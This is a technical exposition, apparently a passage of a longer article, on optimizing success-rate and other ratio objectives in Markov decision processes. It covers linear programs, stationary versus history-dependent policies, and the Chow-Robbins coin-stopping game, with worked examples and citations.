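| Fixed rule | $u$ | $v$ | Success rate, $(0.9u+0.3v)/(u+v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt only easy tasks | 0.5 | 0 | 90% |
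| Attempt everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Attempt only hard tasks | 0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Skip everything | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

An agent that attempts all easy tasks and half of the hard ones is halfway between the first two corners. Its success rate is 0.525/0.75, or 70 percent, which is closer to 60 than to 90 because the second corner's rule makes more attempts and so gets more weight. Randomizing can match the best corner but can't beat it. For example, an agent that attempts a quarter of the easy tasks and no hard ones still succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts. The argument requires a positive denominator everywhere, which rules out the last corner, where the agent attempts nothing.

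### One linear program instead of several

Dinkelbach's method finds the best ratio by solving a series of ordinary MDPs. The Charnes-Cooper transformation makes it possible to solve a single linear program instead. It divides every entry of $x$ by the denominator, giving new variables $y(s,a)=x(s,a)/D(x)$ and $t=1/D(x)$. While $x$ measures shares of time, $y(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ per attempt. For discounted totals, the program is

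$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,y(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,y(s,a)=1,\\ &\sum_a y(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')\,t\quad\text{for every }s',\\ &y\ge 0,\quad t\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The fraction disappears because the first constraint fixes the denominator at 1. For long-run averages, $\gamma=1$, so the right side of the second constraint is zero. The solution $y$ gives a policy in which the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a)/\sum_b y(s,b)$. At a corner of the feasible set, one action in state $s$ has probability 1.

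In the solution to the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent skips one hard task for each easy task it attempts. The objective is then 0.9, and $t$ is 2 because the agent takes two steps per attempt on average.

In *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich (2023) credit Cyrus Derman (1962) with reducing these problems to linear programming for long-run averages, and Aggarwal and colleagues (1977) with doing so for discounted totals.

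The program also yields the exchange rate $\lambda^*$. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. The optimal value of the variable for the constraint that fixes the denominator is the best ratio. *On Non-Cooperative Perfect Information Semi-Markov Games* (Bakshi and Sinha, 2022) uses such a pair of programs for processes in which the denominator is elapsed time. One fixes the expected time at 1. The other finds the smallest $\lambda$ for which no policy from the given start has an expected reward greater than $\lambda$ times its expected time. Dinkelbach's function $F$ reaches zero at this $\lambda$.

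For long-run ratios with a single recurrent class, von Essen and Jobstmann keep the ratio as the objective and solve a short series of linear programs, using Isbell and Marlow's procedure from 1956. In their main example, a server can acknowledge only one of two clients at a time, and a request lapses unless the server acknowledges it in the same step or the next. One client sends a request at half of all steps, while the other becomes more insistent when the server ignores it. The model has 24 states, and their program built and solved it in less than a tenth of a second. The best rule serves about 10 of every 12 requests. It generally favors the insistent client, but serves the other one when only that client has a request left over from the previous step. A fixed rule can use this information about the past because the state already records which requests are waiting.

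### A denominator raised to a power

The corner argument also covers some criteria that are not quite ratios. Zadorojniy and colleagues divide expected reward by a power of expected risk,

$$\frac{r(\pi)}{d(\pi)^{\omega}},\qquad 0\le\omega\le 1.$$

Risk here is an expected total, such as the expected number of attempts, rather than a variance. Each action in each state adds a fixed amount to that total. At $\omega=0$ risk doesn't matter and the problem is an ordinary MDP, while at $\omega=1$ the criterion is the ratio of expected reward to risk. Suppose one fixed rule has an expected reward of 4 and a risk of 1, and another has an expected reward of 9 and a risk of 4. The first rule is better at $\omega=1$, scoring 4 against 2.25, but the second is better at $\omega=1/2$, scoring 4.5 against 4.

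Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other stationary policy, under three assumptions:

- Uniqueness: if a deterministic policy has the highest reward for its level of risk, no other policy that is deterministic, or randomizes between two actions in a single state, ties with it.
- Irreducibility: under every deterministic policy, the process can get from any state to any other.
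- Positivity: every policy has positive expected reward and positive expected risk.

The algorithm starts with the policy that has the lowest risk. At each step it changes the action in one state, choosing the change with the largest gain in reward per unit of added risk. It continues until no single change adds risk, then picks the policy with the best score it has visited. These policies are the breakpoints of a curve that gives the highest reward for each level of risk. Between two breakpoints the curve is a straight line, where the agent randomizes between two actions in one state. Zadorojniy and colleagues show that the score on such a line is always highest at one of its ends.

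In the numerical example with $\omega=1/2$, a mixture of the two rules can score lower than either rule alone. If the second rule has a weight of 2/15, the reward is 4.67 and the risk is 1.4, so the score is about 3.94.

Uniqueness and irreducibility mainly help the algorithm move reliably from one policy to the next, and Zadorojniy and colleagues note that small changes to the model can produce both. A shorter argument shows that a deterministic optimum exists without uniqueness. For any $t\ge0$, the policies that score at most $t$ are those with $r(\pi)-t\,d(\pi)^\omega\le0$. Because $d^\omega$ is concave for powers up to 1, the left side is convex, so mixing occupancy measures that score at most $t$ can't produce a score above $t$. For long-run averages, irreducibility still matters because it guarantees the single recurrent class that the corner argument relies on.

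Positivity of the reward matters more. Suppose $\omega=1/2$ and the agent can only lose. One rule has a reward of −1.25 and a risk of 0.25, and another has a reward of −5 and a risk of 4, so both score −2.5. A mixture with a weight of 1/5 on the second rule has a reward of −2 and a risk of 1, which scores −2 and beats both. (With powers above 1, randomizing can help even when rewards are positive.)

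If the actions in every state also have the same order from least to most risky, the algorithm's running time depends only on the number of states and actions, not on the size of the numbers in the model. Zadorojniy and colleagues have investments in mind, where a larger stake is riskier. They say that without such an assumption, whether an algorithm this fast exists is an open problem even for the plain ratio.

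### Best from one start or from every start

For discounted totals, the starting distribution $\mu$ appears in the constraints, so it can affect which corner is best. In the run with two certain failures before the choice, suppose each attempt is discounted by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before and, for simplicity, each of the ten tasks in the long option contributes 0.8 successes. From the start, the ratio of discounted totals is 0.59 for the long option and 0.30 for the short one, so the long option is better. From the choice onward, the ratios are 0.80 and 1.00, so the short option is better. A fixed rule is optimal from each starting point, but the two rules assign different actions to the same state.

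Long-run averages with a single recurrent class don't have this problem, because the process ends up in the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. *Semi-Symbolic Computation of Efficient Controllers in Probabilistic Environments* (Von Essen, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a production line that is either working or broken. The controller can run a working line at three speeds, and the goal is to minimize the cost per item. A repair attempt costs 5 units, produces nothing and succeeds 99 percent of the time.

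| Speed | Items per step | Running cost per step | Chance of breaking down | Long-run cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 2 | 10% | 2.51 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 15% | 2.38 |
| Fast | 3 | 7 | 20% | 2.67 |

Each working step leads to $b/0.99$ repair attempts on average, where $b$ is the chance of breaking down. At medium speed, the cost per item is therefore $(4+5\times0.15/0.99)/2$, or about 2.38. Slow and medium have the same running cost per item, but at medium speed the repair cost is spread over twice as many items. Medium is the best speed whether the line starts out working or broken, and however many repairs it has already needed.

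The same is true of the run that repeats forever with two new failures before each choice, where always taking the long option gives a long-run rate of 2/3 from every point in the cycle. Randomizing doesn't improve on this, because an agent that takes the long option with probability $q$ has a long-run rate of $(1+7q)/(3+9q)$, which is highest at $q=1$.

Suppose the agent stands at a choice and counts only future attempts. What it prefers then depends on how many choices are left.

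| Choices left, including this one | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |
| 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 16/22 ≈ 73% |
| 10 | 10/28 ≈ 36% | 80/118 ≈ 68% |
| 100 | 100/298 ≈ 34% | 800/1198 ≈ 67% |
| No limit | 1/3 ≈ 33% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |

When two or more choices remain, the best plan is to take the long option at every one of them, because its nine extra attempts have a success rate of 7/9, above the overall rate. The short option looks better only when a single choice is left. In a run of 100 cycles, an agent with forward-only evaluation therefore abandons its plan once, at the end. It completes 793 of 1,191 tasks instead of 800 of 1,200, which lowers its success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the run never ends, there is no last choice and the inconsistency disappears. Whole-record evaluation then leads to the same decision as forward-only evaluation,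 because any finite record eventually becomes a negligible part of the total.

### Long-run ratios within a single run

The corner argument concerns ratios of expected totals. *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* (Gimbert, 2007) gives a different argument that applies when the criterion is the long-run ratio of each run, averaged over runs. It uses two properties of the payoff, which is the number a criterion assigns to an infinite run.

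A payoff is prefix-independent if removing any finite beginning from a run leaves its payoff unchanged. It is submixing if interleaving two runs never produces a payoff higher than both. More exactly, if a run consists of alternating finite blocks $u_0v_0u_1v_1\dots$, then

$$\varphi(u_0v_0u_1v_1\cdots)\le\max\{\varphi(u_0u_1\cdots),\ \varphi(v_0v_1\cdots)\}.$$

Gimbert proves that if a payoff has both properties, every finite MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that maximizes the expected payoff. His definition of optimality requires the policy to do this from every starting state, so a single policy is enough even if the process has several recurrent classes.

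The proof removes actions one state at a time. Suppose the actions at some state are split into two groups. Each return to that state begins a new cycle, which opens with an action from one group or the other. Joining all the cycles that open with an action from the first group gives one run, and joining the rest gives another. By the submixing property, the original run can't be better than both, so the agent can discard one group without loss. Prefix independence covers runs in which one kind of cycle eventually stops. Repeating this leaves one action in each state.

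Long-run ratios are submixing because combining the totals behind two ratios gives a ratio between them. In the repeated run, alternating between cycles of 8 in 12 and 1 in 3 gives 9 in 15, or 60 percent, which is less than the two thirds from repeating only the long cycle.

Prefix independence holds if the denominator keeps growing, because any finite beginning then becomes negligible. It may fail if the agent can stop making attempts. Suppose the agent with easy and hard tasks attempts one easy task, then skips every later task if it succeeds and attempts every later easy task if it fails. With probability 0.9 its success rate stays at 100 percent, and otherwise the rate tends to 90 percent, so the expected long-run rate is 99 percent. No fixed rule does better than 90 percent, because its actions cannot depend on whether the first attempt succeeded.

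In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (2024), Chen, Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every action has a positive cost. Von Essen and Jobstmann allow zero costs in the denominator, but define the ratio so that no finite initial part of a run affects it. Under their definition, a run has a ratio of zero if both totals eventually stop changing. Because they minimize the ratio, they reverse the submixing inequality. They also outline how Gimbert's proof adapts to minimization and to infinite values.

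If the running ratio does not converge, the choice of limit in the criterion matters. The submixing inequality holds for the highest level to which the ratio keeps returning, but not for the lowest. Two runs may each swing between good and bad stretches, and interleaving them so that the swings cancel gives a steady ratio above both runs' lowest levels. A fixed rule is still enough when the criterion uses the lowest level, provided all costs are positive. Under a stationary policy, the running ratio converges with probability one, so its highest and lowest levels are equal. A fixed rule that is best for the highest level therefore achieves the same value for the lowest, and no policy can do better because the lowest level never exceeds the highest.

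Gimbert's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a discounted sum depends heavily on the beginning of a run, yet some fixed rule always maximizes it.

### Adding a task that must recur

A fixed rule may no longer be enough if the agent must also complete a task. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such tasks as requirements on the order and repetition of events. Chen and colleagues study one of the simplest, a surveillance task, in which the agent must visit certain target states infinitely often with probability one.

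In the repeated run, suppose each short option leads through a room that the agent has to keep inspecting. Always taking the long option gives the best success rate, two thirds, but the agent never inspects the room. Always taking the short option satisfies the requirement but gives only one third. No other stationary deterministic policy is available, and the agent has two ways to do better:

- It can randomize. If it takes the short option with probability 0.01, it inspects the room infinitely often and has a success rate of 7.93/11.91, or 66.6 percent.
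- It can use memory. If it takes the short option only at choices number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it inspects the room infinitely often and its success rate tends to exactly two thirds.

Gimbert's theorem doesn't apply here because the combined criterion is not submixing. If a run that neglects the task has a payoff of zero, the long cycles alone score zero and the short cycles alone score one third. Interleaving the two, with the short cycles increasingly rare, scores two thirds, which is more than either scores alone.

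Chen and colleagues point out that finite memory is not always enough to reach the best efficiency, and that an agent with unlimited memory that does reach it visits the targets less and less often. They therefore accept a small loss $\epsilon$ and prove that some stationary policy always comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value. If the agent can get from every state to every other, they compute the fixed rule with the best efficiency and take a second policy that visits every state. At each step, the agent follows the second policy with a small probability $\delta$ and the first otherwise.

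They also derive how small $\delta$ must be. In their formula, the loss depends on the change in reward minus $J$ times the change in cost, where $J$, the best efficiency, acts as the exchange rate between cost and reward. In the example with the inspected room, each switch from the long to the short option gives up 7 successes and saves 9 attempts. At a rate of 2/3, the saved attempts are worth 6 successes, so each inspection causes a net loss of one success.

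A less efficient second policy requires a smaller $\delta$, so the agent visits the targets less often. Chen and colleagues leave open how to visit them as often as possible for a given loss. The conflict doesn't arise in their case study, where a robot collects items on a nine-by-nine grid and delivers them to two corners, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The most efficient rule keeps the robot circulating among six cells near the better corner. The robot already makes deliveries there forever, so it doesn't need to randomize.

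### When the process can be trapped

The ratio of expectations becomes time-inconsistent again if chance can send the process into separate recurrent classes. Suppose a single coin toss sends the process into one of two regions that it can never leave. After heads, the agent repeats a ten-step loop in which it fails two tasks. After tails, it repeats a ten-step loop in which it chooses each time between 1 success in 1 attempt and 8 successes in 10 attempts.

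The expected totals per loop are the same as in the earlier coin-toss example, so the agent again prefers the long option before the toss and the short one after tails. Repeating the loops forever doesn't change this, because a run that landed tails never includes the failures that follow heads. If the process instead tossed the coin before every loop, the failures would keep occurring. The process would then have a single recurrent class, and the long option would give a ratio of 2/3 from every point.

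For each starting state, some fixed rule is still optimal. According to a 2017 theorem of Sinha and Mondal, cited by Bakshi and Sinha, the ratio of expected long-run totals has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the starting state and the current state. This is because setting the exchange rate $\lambda$ to the best ratio from a given start turns the objective into an ordinary long-run average, which some stationary deterministic policy maximizes. But $\lambda$ is 2/3 before the toss and 1 after tails, so the rule changes with the starting state. Bakshi and Sinha's linear program therefore handles one starting state at a time and includes extra variables for how the process moves from that state into the different recurrent classes.

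Several recurrent classes are harmless if the agent can always get from any one of them to any other. It can then go from any state to the class with the best ratio, and no mixture of classes has a higher ratio than that class.

Averaging the long-run ratio of each run also avoids the problem, even with traps. As with the expected ratio, the agent prefers the short option both before and after the toss. Von Essen and colleagues use this criterion in an algorithm for processes with several recurrent classes. The algorithm divides the process into parts in which the agent can stay forever, finds the best ratio for each part, and then chooses which part the agent should head for. This choice is an ordinary long-run average problem. On a 668,836-state model of a protocol that lets processes take turns using a shared resource, the algorithm found the shortest waiting time per turn in under two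 minutes.

If the denominator is elapsed time, there is a similar choice between two long-run averages. The ratio-average cost is the expected cost of the first $n$ decisions divided by their expected duration, while the time-average cost is the expected cost up to time $t$ divided by $t$. *On the equivalence of two expected average cost criteria* (2013) examines when the two agree.

When a process can enter a trap, a set of states it can't leave, the reward rate over a fixed number of tasks can differ greatly from the rate over a fixed time. Suppose a coin toss sends a worker to one of two permanent jobs. Each task takes an hour and pays 1 dollar in one job, and takes nine hours and pays nothing in the other. Over $n$ tasks, the expected pay is $n/2$ dollars for $5n$ expected hours, or 10 cents an hour. Over $t$ hours, it is $t/2$ dollars, or 50 cents an hour. The first method gives the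 unpaid job nine times as much weight because its tasks take nine times as long. The second divides by the same number of hours in both jobs, so a choice within one job can't affect the weight of the other. The best rule before the toss is therefore still the best one after it.

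## When the ratio is taken within each run, the record must be remembered

A fixed rule from states to actions is often enough to optimize the ratio of expectations or the long-run ratio. When runs are finite, such a rule is often not enough for the expected ratio, $E[N/D]$, because an action's effect on a run's ratio depends on the $N$ and $D$ accumulated so far.

In an earlier example, half of all runs begin with 1 success in 1 attempt and the other half with 0 in 3. The agent then chooses between a single task it is certain to complete and a series of four, of which it is certain to complete three. Always taking the single task gives an expected ratio of (100% + 25%)/2, or 62.5 percent, and always taking the series gives 61.4 percent. The agent can get 71.4 percent by taking the single task after the good opening and the series after the bad one, but only if it remembers how the run began.

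### Why no single exchange rate works

Dinkelbach's method finds the best ratio of expectations by subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each attempt. In this example, no penalty singles out the plan with the best expected ratio. The single task is worth $1-\lambda$ and the series $3-4\lambda$, whichever opening came before. The agent therefore takes the series after both openings if $\lambda$ is below 2/3, and the single task after both if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 all plans tie, so the method can't identify the best one.

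$E[N]-\lambda E[D]$ depends only on the two averages, while $E[N/D]$ also depends on which numerators occur with which denominators. Suppose one policy leads to 1 success in 1 attempt or 0 in 3, with equal probability, and another leads to 0 in 1 or 1 in 3, also with equal probability. Both average half a success and two attempts, so they have the same value of $E[N]-\lambda E[D]$ at every $\lambda$, but their expected ratios are 1/2 and 1/6. The separate distributions of $N$ and $D$ are also the same under both policies, so the ratios differ only because of how successes and attempts are paired.

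A price does appear if we look at one step at a time. When a step adds $\Delta n$ successes and $\Delta d$ attempts to a record of $n$ in $d$, the ratio changes by

$$\frac{n+\Delta n}{d+\Delta d}-\frac{n}{d}=\frac{\Delta n-\frac{n}{d}\,\Delta d}{d+\Delta d}.$$

The numerator is a sum that uses the run's own success rate so far as the conversion rate between its terms. The F-measure algorithm used the same formula, but its running ratio settled at the best value and the past stopped mattering. A short run ends before the ratio settles, so each run has its own conversion rate. Each run also has its own weight, because dividing by $d+\Delta d$ makes each success matter less in a longer record.

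### Adding the record to the state

The agent can plan with the Bellman equation again if it adds the record to the state, as in Peng and colleagues' recursion. In that recursion, it receives $n/d$ when the run ends and nothing before. It can instead receive the change in the ratio at every step, starting from a value of zero before the first attempt. A run of success, failure, success has ratios 1, 1/2 and 2/3, so its rewards are 1, −1/2 and 1/6, which add up to the final 2/3. The agent receives 1/6 for the last success, but it would have received nothing for a success after a perfect record. For any run, both kinds of reward add up to the same total if the agent doesn't discount later rewards.

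Nägele and colleagues prove that this works for any function $f$ of the rewards in a run. They define the new reward at each step as the change in $f$, and add to the state whatever summary of past rewards is needed to calculate that change. Every policy's expected total reward in the new MDP then equals its expected value of $f$ in the original problem, so standard planning and learning methods apply unchanged and keep their guarantees.

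A two-step problem shows why the summary is needed. The agent maximizes the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0. After −1, the certain 0 is better, because the minimum is already −1 and the gamble can only lower it. This plan has a value of −0.15, compared with −0.2 for always gambling and −0.5 for never gambling. An earlier algorithm without the summary produced the rule of never gambling, the worse of the two fixed rules.

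The optimal plan is time-consistent under whole-record evaluation because the expected ratio satisfies independence. The agent follows a fixed rule on the augmented states, but it takes the single task on one visit to a state $s$ and the series on the next. An observer who sees only $s$ might therefore conclude that the agent's goal has changed or that it is choosing at random.

### Stopping a series of coin tosses

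A game with a fair coin is a simple example of how much remembering the record can help. The agent must toss at least once, may stop after any toss, and receives the proportion of heads, $N/D$, as its payoff, where $N$ is the number of heads and $D$ is the number of tosses.

The coin is the same at every toss, so the original state gives the agent no useful information. An agent that ignores the results has an expected proportion of 1/2, whether it stops after a fixed number of tosses or chooses that number at random. It can do better than 1/2 only by remembering the results.

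Suppose it may toss at most twice. If the first toss is heads, it has a proportion of 1 and should stop. If the first toss is tails, it has nothing to lose and tosses again, which gives 1/2 or 0 with equal probability. The expected proportion is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.625.$$

With at most three tosses, the agent again stops after an initial head. After tails and then heads, its proportion is 1/2. A third toss would give 2/3 or 1/3, which also averages 1/2, so stopping and tossing again are equally good. After two tails it tosses again and averages 1/6. An initial tail is thus worth (1/2 + 1/6)/2 = 1/3, and the game is worth (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. Allowing a fourth toss raises the value to about 0.693. It also makes tossing again strictly better than stopping after one head and one tail, because the agent can stop at 2/3 if the next toss is heads and toss once more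 if it is tails.

None of this improves the ratio of expectations. Let $X_i$ be 1 if toss $i$ is heads and 0 otherwise. Whether the agent makes toss $i$ depends only on the tosses before it, so it is independent of $X_i$. Each toss that the agent makes therefore adds half a head on average, and

$$E[N]=\sum_{i\ge1}E[X_i]\,\Pr(D\ge i)=\tfrac12\,E[D].$$

This is a case of Wald's identity, which holds for any stopping rule with a finite expected number of tosses. In 1,000 typical runs under the two-toss rule, 500 runs end with 1 head in 1 toss, 250 with 1 in 2 and 250 with 0 in 2. The proportions average 62.5 percent, but the runs contain 750 heads in 1,500 tosses, or 50 percent. The agent raises the average by ending good runs early and extending bad ones, because each run counts equally in the average however many tosses it contains.

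Wald's identity also shows why an exchange rate $\lambda$ between heads and tosses can't pick out the best stopping rule. The expected value of heads minus $\lambda$ times tosses is $(\tfrac12-\lambda)E[D]$, so the agent tosses as often as possible when $\lambda$ is below 1/2 and only once when it is above 1/2. Both rules have an expected proportion of heads of 1/2. At $\lambda=1/2$ all stopping rules tie, including the one with the highest expected proportion.

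### The game without a limit

If there is no limit on the number of tosses, this is the Chow-Robbins game, which Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analyzed in 1965. According to *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (Elton, 2022), Leo Breiman seems to have posed the problem a year earlier in connection with tests of extrasensory perception. A subject who can decide when such a test ends can produce an impressive hit rate by luck alone.

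A very simple rule already does well. Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, considers an agent that stops as soon as heads outnumber tails. This can only happen after an odd number of tosses, $2k+1$, of which $k+1$ are heads. The number of sequences that first reach a lead at that point is the Catalan number $C_k=\binom{2k}{k}/(k+1)$, and each sequence has probability $2^{-(2k+1)}$. The expected proportion is therefore

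$$\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{C_k}{2^{2k+1}}\cdot\frac{k+1}{2k+1}=\frac{\pi}{4}\approx0.785.$$

Waiting for a larger lead lowers the expected ratio. Bruss and Paindaveine (2025), in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, show that stopping at a lead of two gives $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and stopping at a lead of three gives $3(1-\pi/4)$, or about 0.644. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2026), in *Estimating Many Constants With a Coin*, use a computer program to extend such calculations to other settings.

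Under these rules, an agent tossing a fair coin is certain to reach a lead eventually, but the expected number of tosses is infinite, so Wald's identity doesn't apply and the ratio of expectations is undefined. If the agent gives up after some large number of tosses, the expected number becomes finite and the ratio of expectations is exactly 1/2, while the expected proportion stays close to $\pi/4$.

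If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the expected wait is finite: an agent that stops as soon as heads outnumber tails makes two tosses on average. Its ratio of expectations is 0.75, the coin's true rate, but its expected proportion of heads is about 0.907 by Bruss and Paindaveine's formula. They interpret the difference as a reporting bias that arises when people continue until they reach a goal and then report their success rate. As the required lead grows, the expected proportion falls toward 0.75.

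### The best stopping rule

The best rule for the unlimited game depends on the full record. If $V(a,n)$ is the value of having $a$ heads in $n$ tosses, then

$$V(a,n)=\max\Big(\frac an,\ \frac{V(a,n+1)+V(a+1,n+1)}{2}\Big).$$

This is the Bellman equation on the augmented state, but there is no last toss from which to work backwards. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, solve this problem by starting from upper and lower bounds after ten million tosses. For the lower bound, they use the fact that an agent with a proportion below 1/2 can always wait until it is back to at least 1/2. For the upper bound, they imagine an agent that can see all future tosses and stops at the best moment. They prove that even this agent can't expect more than

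$$\max\Big(\frac an,\frac12\Big)+\min\Big(\frac14\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}},\ \frac{1}{2\,|2a-n|}\Big).$$

Working backwards from both bounds shows that the game is worth between 0.792953 and 0.792956. The simple rule of stopping at the first lead therefore has an expected payoff less than 0.008 below the optimum.

The numbers of heads and tails so far also determine when to stop. The agent always continues if it doesn't have more heads than tails. With a given lead of heads over tails, it stops early in the game but continues later, when the same lead is a smaller share of the tosses.

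| Lead of heads over tails | Last record at which to stop | First record at which to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 (100%) | 2–1 (66.7%) |
| 2 | 5–3 (62.5%) | 6–4 (60.0%) |
| 3 | 9–6 (60.0%) | 10–7 (58.8%) |
| 4 | 16–12 (57.1%) | 17–13 (56.7%) |
| 5 | 23–18 (56.1%) | 24–19 (55.8%) |

Here too, the proportion alone doesn't determine the best action. The agent continues at 6–4 and stops at 9–6, although both are 60 percent heads. It even continues at 2–1, with 66.7 percent heads, and stops at 5–3, with 62.5 percent, because each new toss changes the proportion more after three tosses than after eight.

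At 2–1, continuing is better than stopping because the agent can keep going after a bad toss. An agent that looked only one toss ahead would stop, since the next toss lowers the proportion by about 4 percentage points on average. Medina and Zeilberger (2009), in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question*, calculate that continuing is worth more than 0.6693, against 0.6667 for stopping, correcting an earlier claim that the agent should stop.

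The advantage is so small that it depends on how many tosses remain. Medina and Zeilberger study a version with a limited number of tosses, in which an agent that reaches the limit receives at least 1/2. At 2–1, the agent should stop if the limit is 50 tosses or fewer and continue if it is 51 or more. At 10–7, continuing is better only if the limit is at least 1,421. In a game with a limit, the agent therefore has to know how many tosses remain as well as its record.

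Proving that the agent should stop is harder than proving that it should continue, because it requires a bound on every possible way of playing on, not just one way that beats the current proportion. The record 5–3 remained open until Häggström and Wästlund settled it. At 16–12, stopping and continuing differ in value by less than 0.00001, and a calculation that started from one million tosses couldn't determine which is better.

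Christensen and Fischer (2019), in *On the Sn/n-Problem*, get a tighter upper bound by replacing the coin with Brownian motion, a continuous random process for which the best stopping rule is known exactly. With this bound, looking one toss ahead is enough to show that continuing at 5–3 is worth at most 0.6244, less than the 0.625 the agent gets by stopping. They place the value of the game between 0.7929535064082 and 0.7929535064091 and determine the best action for every record up to 100,000 tosses. The agent should stop at all seven records that Häggström and Wästlund had left undecided among the first 1,000 tosses.

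Elton then derives a formula for the lead at which the agent should stop after $n$ tosses:

$$k_n=\Big\lceil 0.840\sqrt n-\tfrac12+0.215\,n^{-1/4}\Big\rceil,$$

with the constants rounded and the brackets meaning that the result is rounded up. He proves that it is correct for almost all $n$, in the sense that the share of possible exceptions tends to zero. After 10,000 tosses the agent needs a lead of about 84, or 50.4 percent heads.

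### When a single run is what counts

The same choice between averaging first and evaluating first arises for many other objectives. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) studies agents whose cost is a function $f$ of the occupancy measure. For instance, an agent may want to visit all states equally often or match a demonstrator's behavior. Most earlier methods minimize $f(E[d])$, where $d$ is the occupancy in one run. Santos and colleagues instead minimize $E[f(d)]$ for an agent with a single run.

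They prove that for some problems of this kind, every stationary policy is worse than some time-dependent policy, and every time-dependent policy is worse than some history-dependent one. This remains true when lotteries are allowed. But their theorem concerns convex functions $f$, for which the value of a mixture never exceeds the mixture of the values. A ratio of two linear functions is generally neither convex nor concave, so the theorem doesn't establish the same ordering for ratios.

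Suppose an agent works through two batches of tasks and chooses between the same two methods for each. With the safe method, it attempts ten tasks and completes exactly seven. With the risky method, it is equally likely to complete all ten or to fail at the first task and abandon the rest. The agent wants to maximize its expected success rate over the whole run.

| Rule | What the rule depends on | Expected success rate |
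|---|---|---|
| Safe both times | Nothing | 70.0% |
| Risky both times | Nothing | 70.5% |
| Risky with probability 0.53 each time | A lottery | 72.3% |
| Safe first, then risky | Time | 74.3% |
| Risky first, then risky again after a success and safe after a failure | The record | 79.5% |

Using each method once is better than using either one twice. The lottery sometimes picks the same method both times, so it does worse than a rule that depends on time. The last rule does best because it can respond to the first result. After 10 of 10, the risky method leads to 20 of 20 or 10 of 11, an average of 95.5 percent, while the safe one leads to 85 percent. After 0 of 1, the risky method averages 45.5 percent, while the safe one gives 7 of 11, or 63.6 percent. A failed batch contains only one attempt, so the safe batch that follows makes up most of the record.

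### How large the record becomes

For success rates, the number of augmented states stays manageable. If the agent makes at most one attempt per step, there are $(t+1)(t+2)/2$ possible records after $t$ steps. The agent that can attempt or skip easy and hard tasks therefore has 5,151 possible records after 100 steps, and twice as many augmented states because the current task can be easy or hard. There are about $6.5\times10^{77}$ possible histories, but most of them have the same totals as many others, and the agent doesn't need to distinguish between those.

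Other objectives need a longer summary. Nägele and colleagues show that the summary has a fixed length if $f$ depends only on a few quantities that the agent can update after each reward, such as a sum, a product or a maximum. The mean divided by the standard deviation, for example, needs three numbers: the average reward, the average squared reward and the number of rewards. In the worst case, the agent must store every past reward.

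A short summary can still take very many values. If successes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of successes gives a different total, so the number of records can double at each step. Discounting has a similar effect because it weights the same event differently at each step, so histories with the same counts no longer have the same totals.

Santos and colleagues add to the state the discounted visits to every state-action pair, so the number of augmented states grows combinatorially with the length of the run. They credit Mutti and colleagues with an earlier construction for undiscounted runs that stores the whole history, which limited it to very small problems. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. In the proof, the agent decides whether to include each number in a list, and its cost is the squared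 difference between the sum of the included numbers and a target. A policy with zero cost must therefore choose numbers that add up exactly to the target, and finding such numbers is a well-known hard problem. This cost isn't a ratio, however, and for a success rate with at most one attempt per step, the number of calculations in backward induction grows only polynomially with the number of steps and states.

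An agent can also plan from only its current state and record, instead of solving the problem for every record. Santos and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures at every step. With 4,000 simulations per step, it had a lower cost than the best policy for $f(E[d])$ in eight of nine test problems and tied in the other. In an exploration task on a small grid, its cost was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for that policy. But the method needs a simulator of the environment, and the table of visits may become impractically large.

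The record matters less in long runs. Häggström and Wästlund's bound implies that an agent with 50 heads in 100 tosses can gain at most 4.4 percentage points by choosing when to stop, even if it can see the future. With 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it can gain at most 0.44 points. An agent with a long record can therefore round it without losing much, which is consistent with the result that maximizing a long-run ratio often requires no record.

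### Learning to maximize a Sharpe ratio

Nägele and colleagues test their method on daily investments in the same 11 stock market sectors that Tang and colleagues used. The record here can take a continuous range of values, so the agent has to learn an approximate policy. It maximizes the Sharpe ratio of its daily returns within a run. They compare it with an agent that uses the same learning algorithm but maximizes an older approximation of the Sharpe ratio as a sum of daily rewards. In each of ten periods between 2006 and 2021, they train the agents on five years of data, use the sixth year to select the best one and test it on the seventh.

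| Years | Exact Sharpe ratio as objective | Approximation as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Selection | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.18 |
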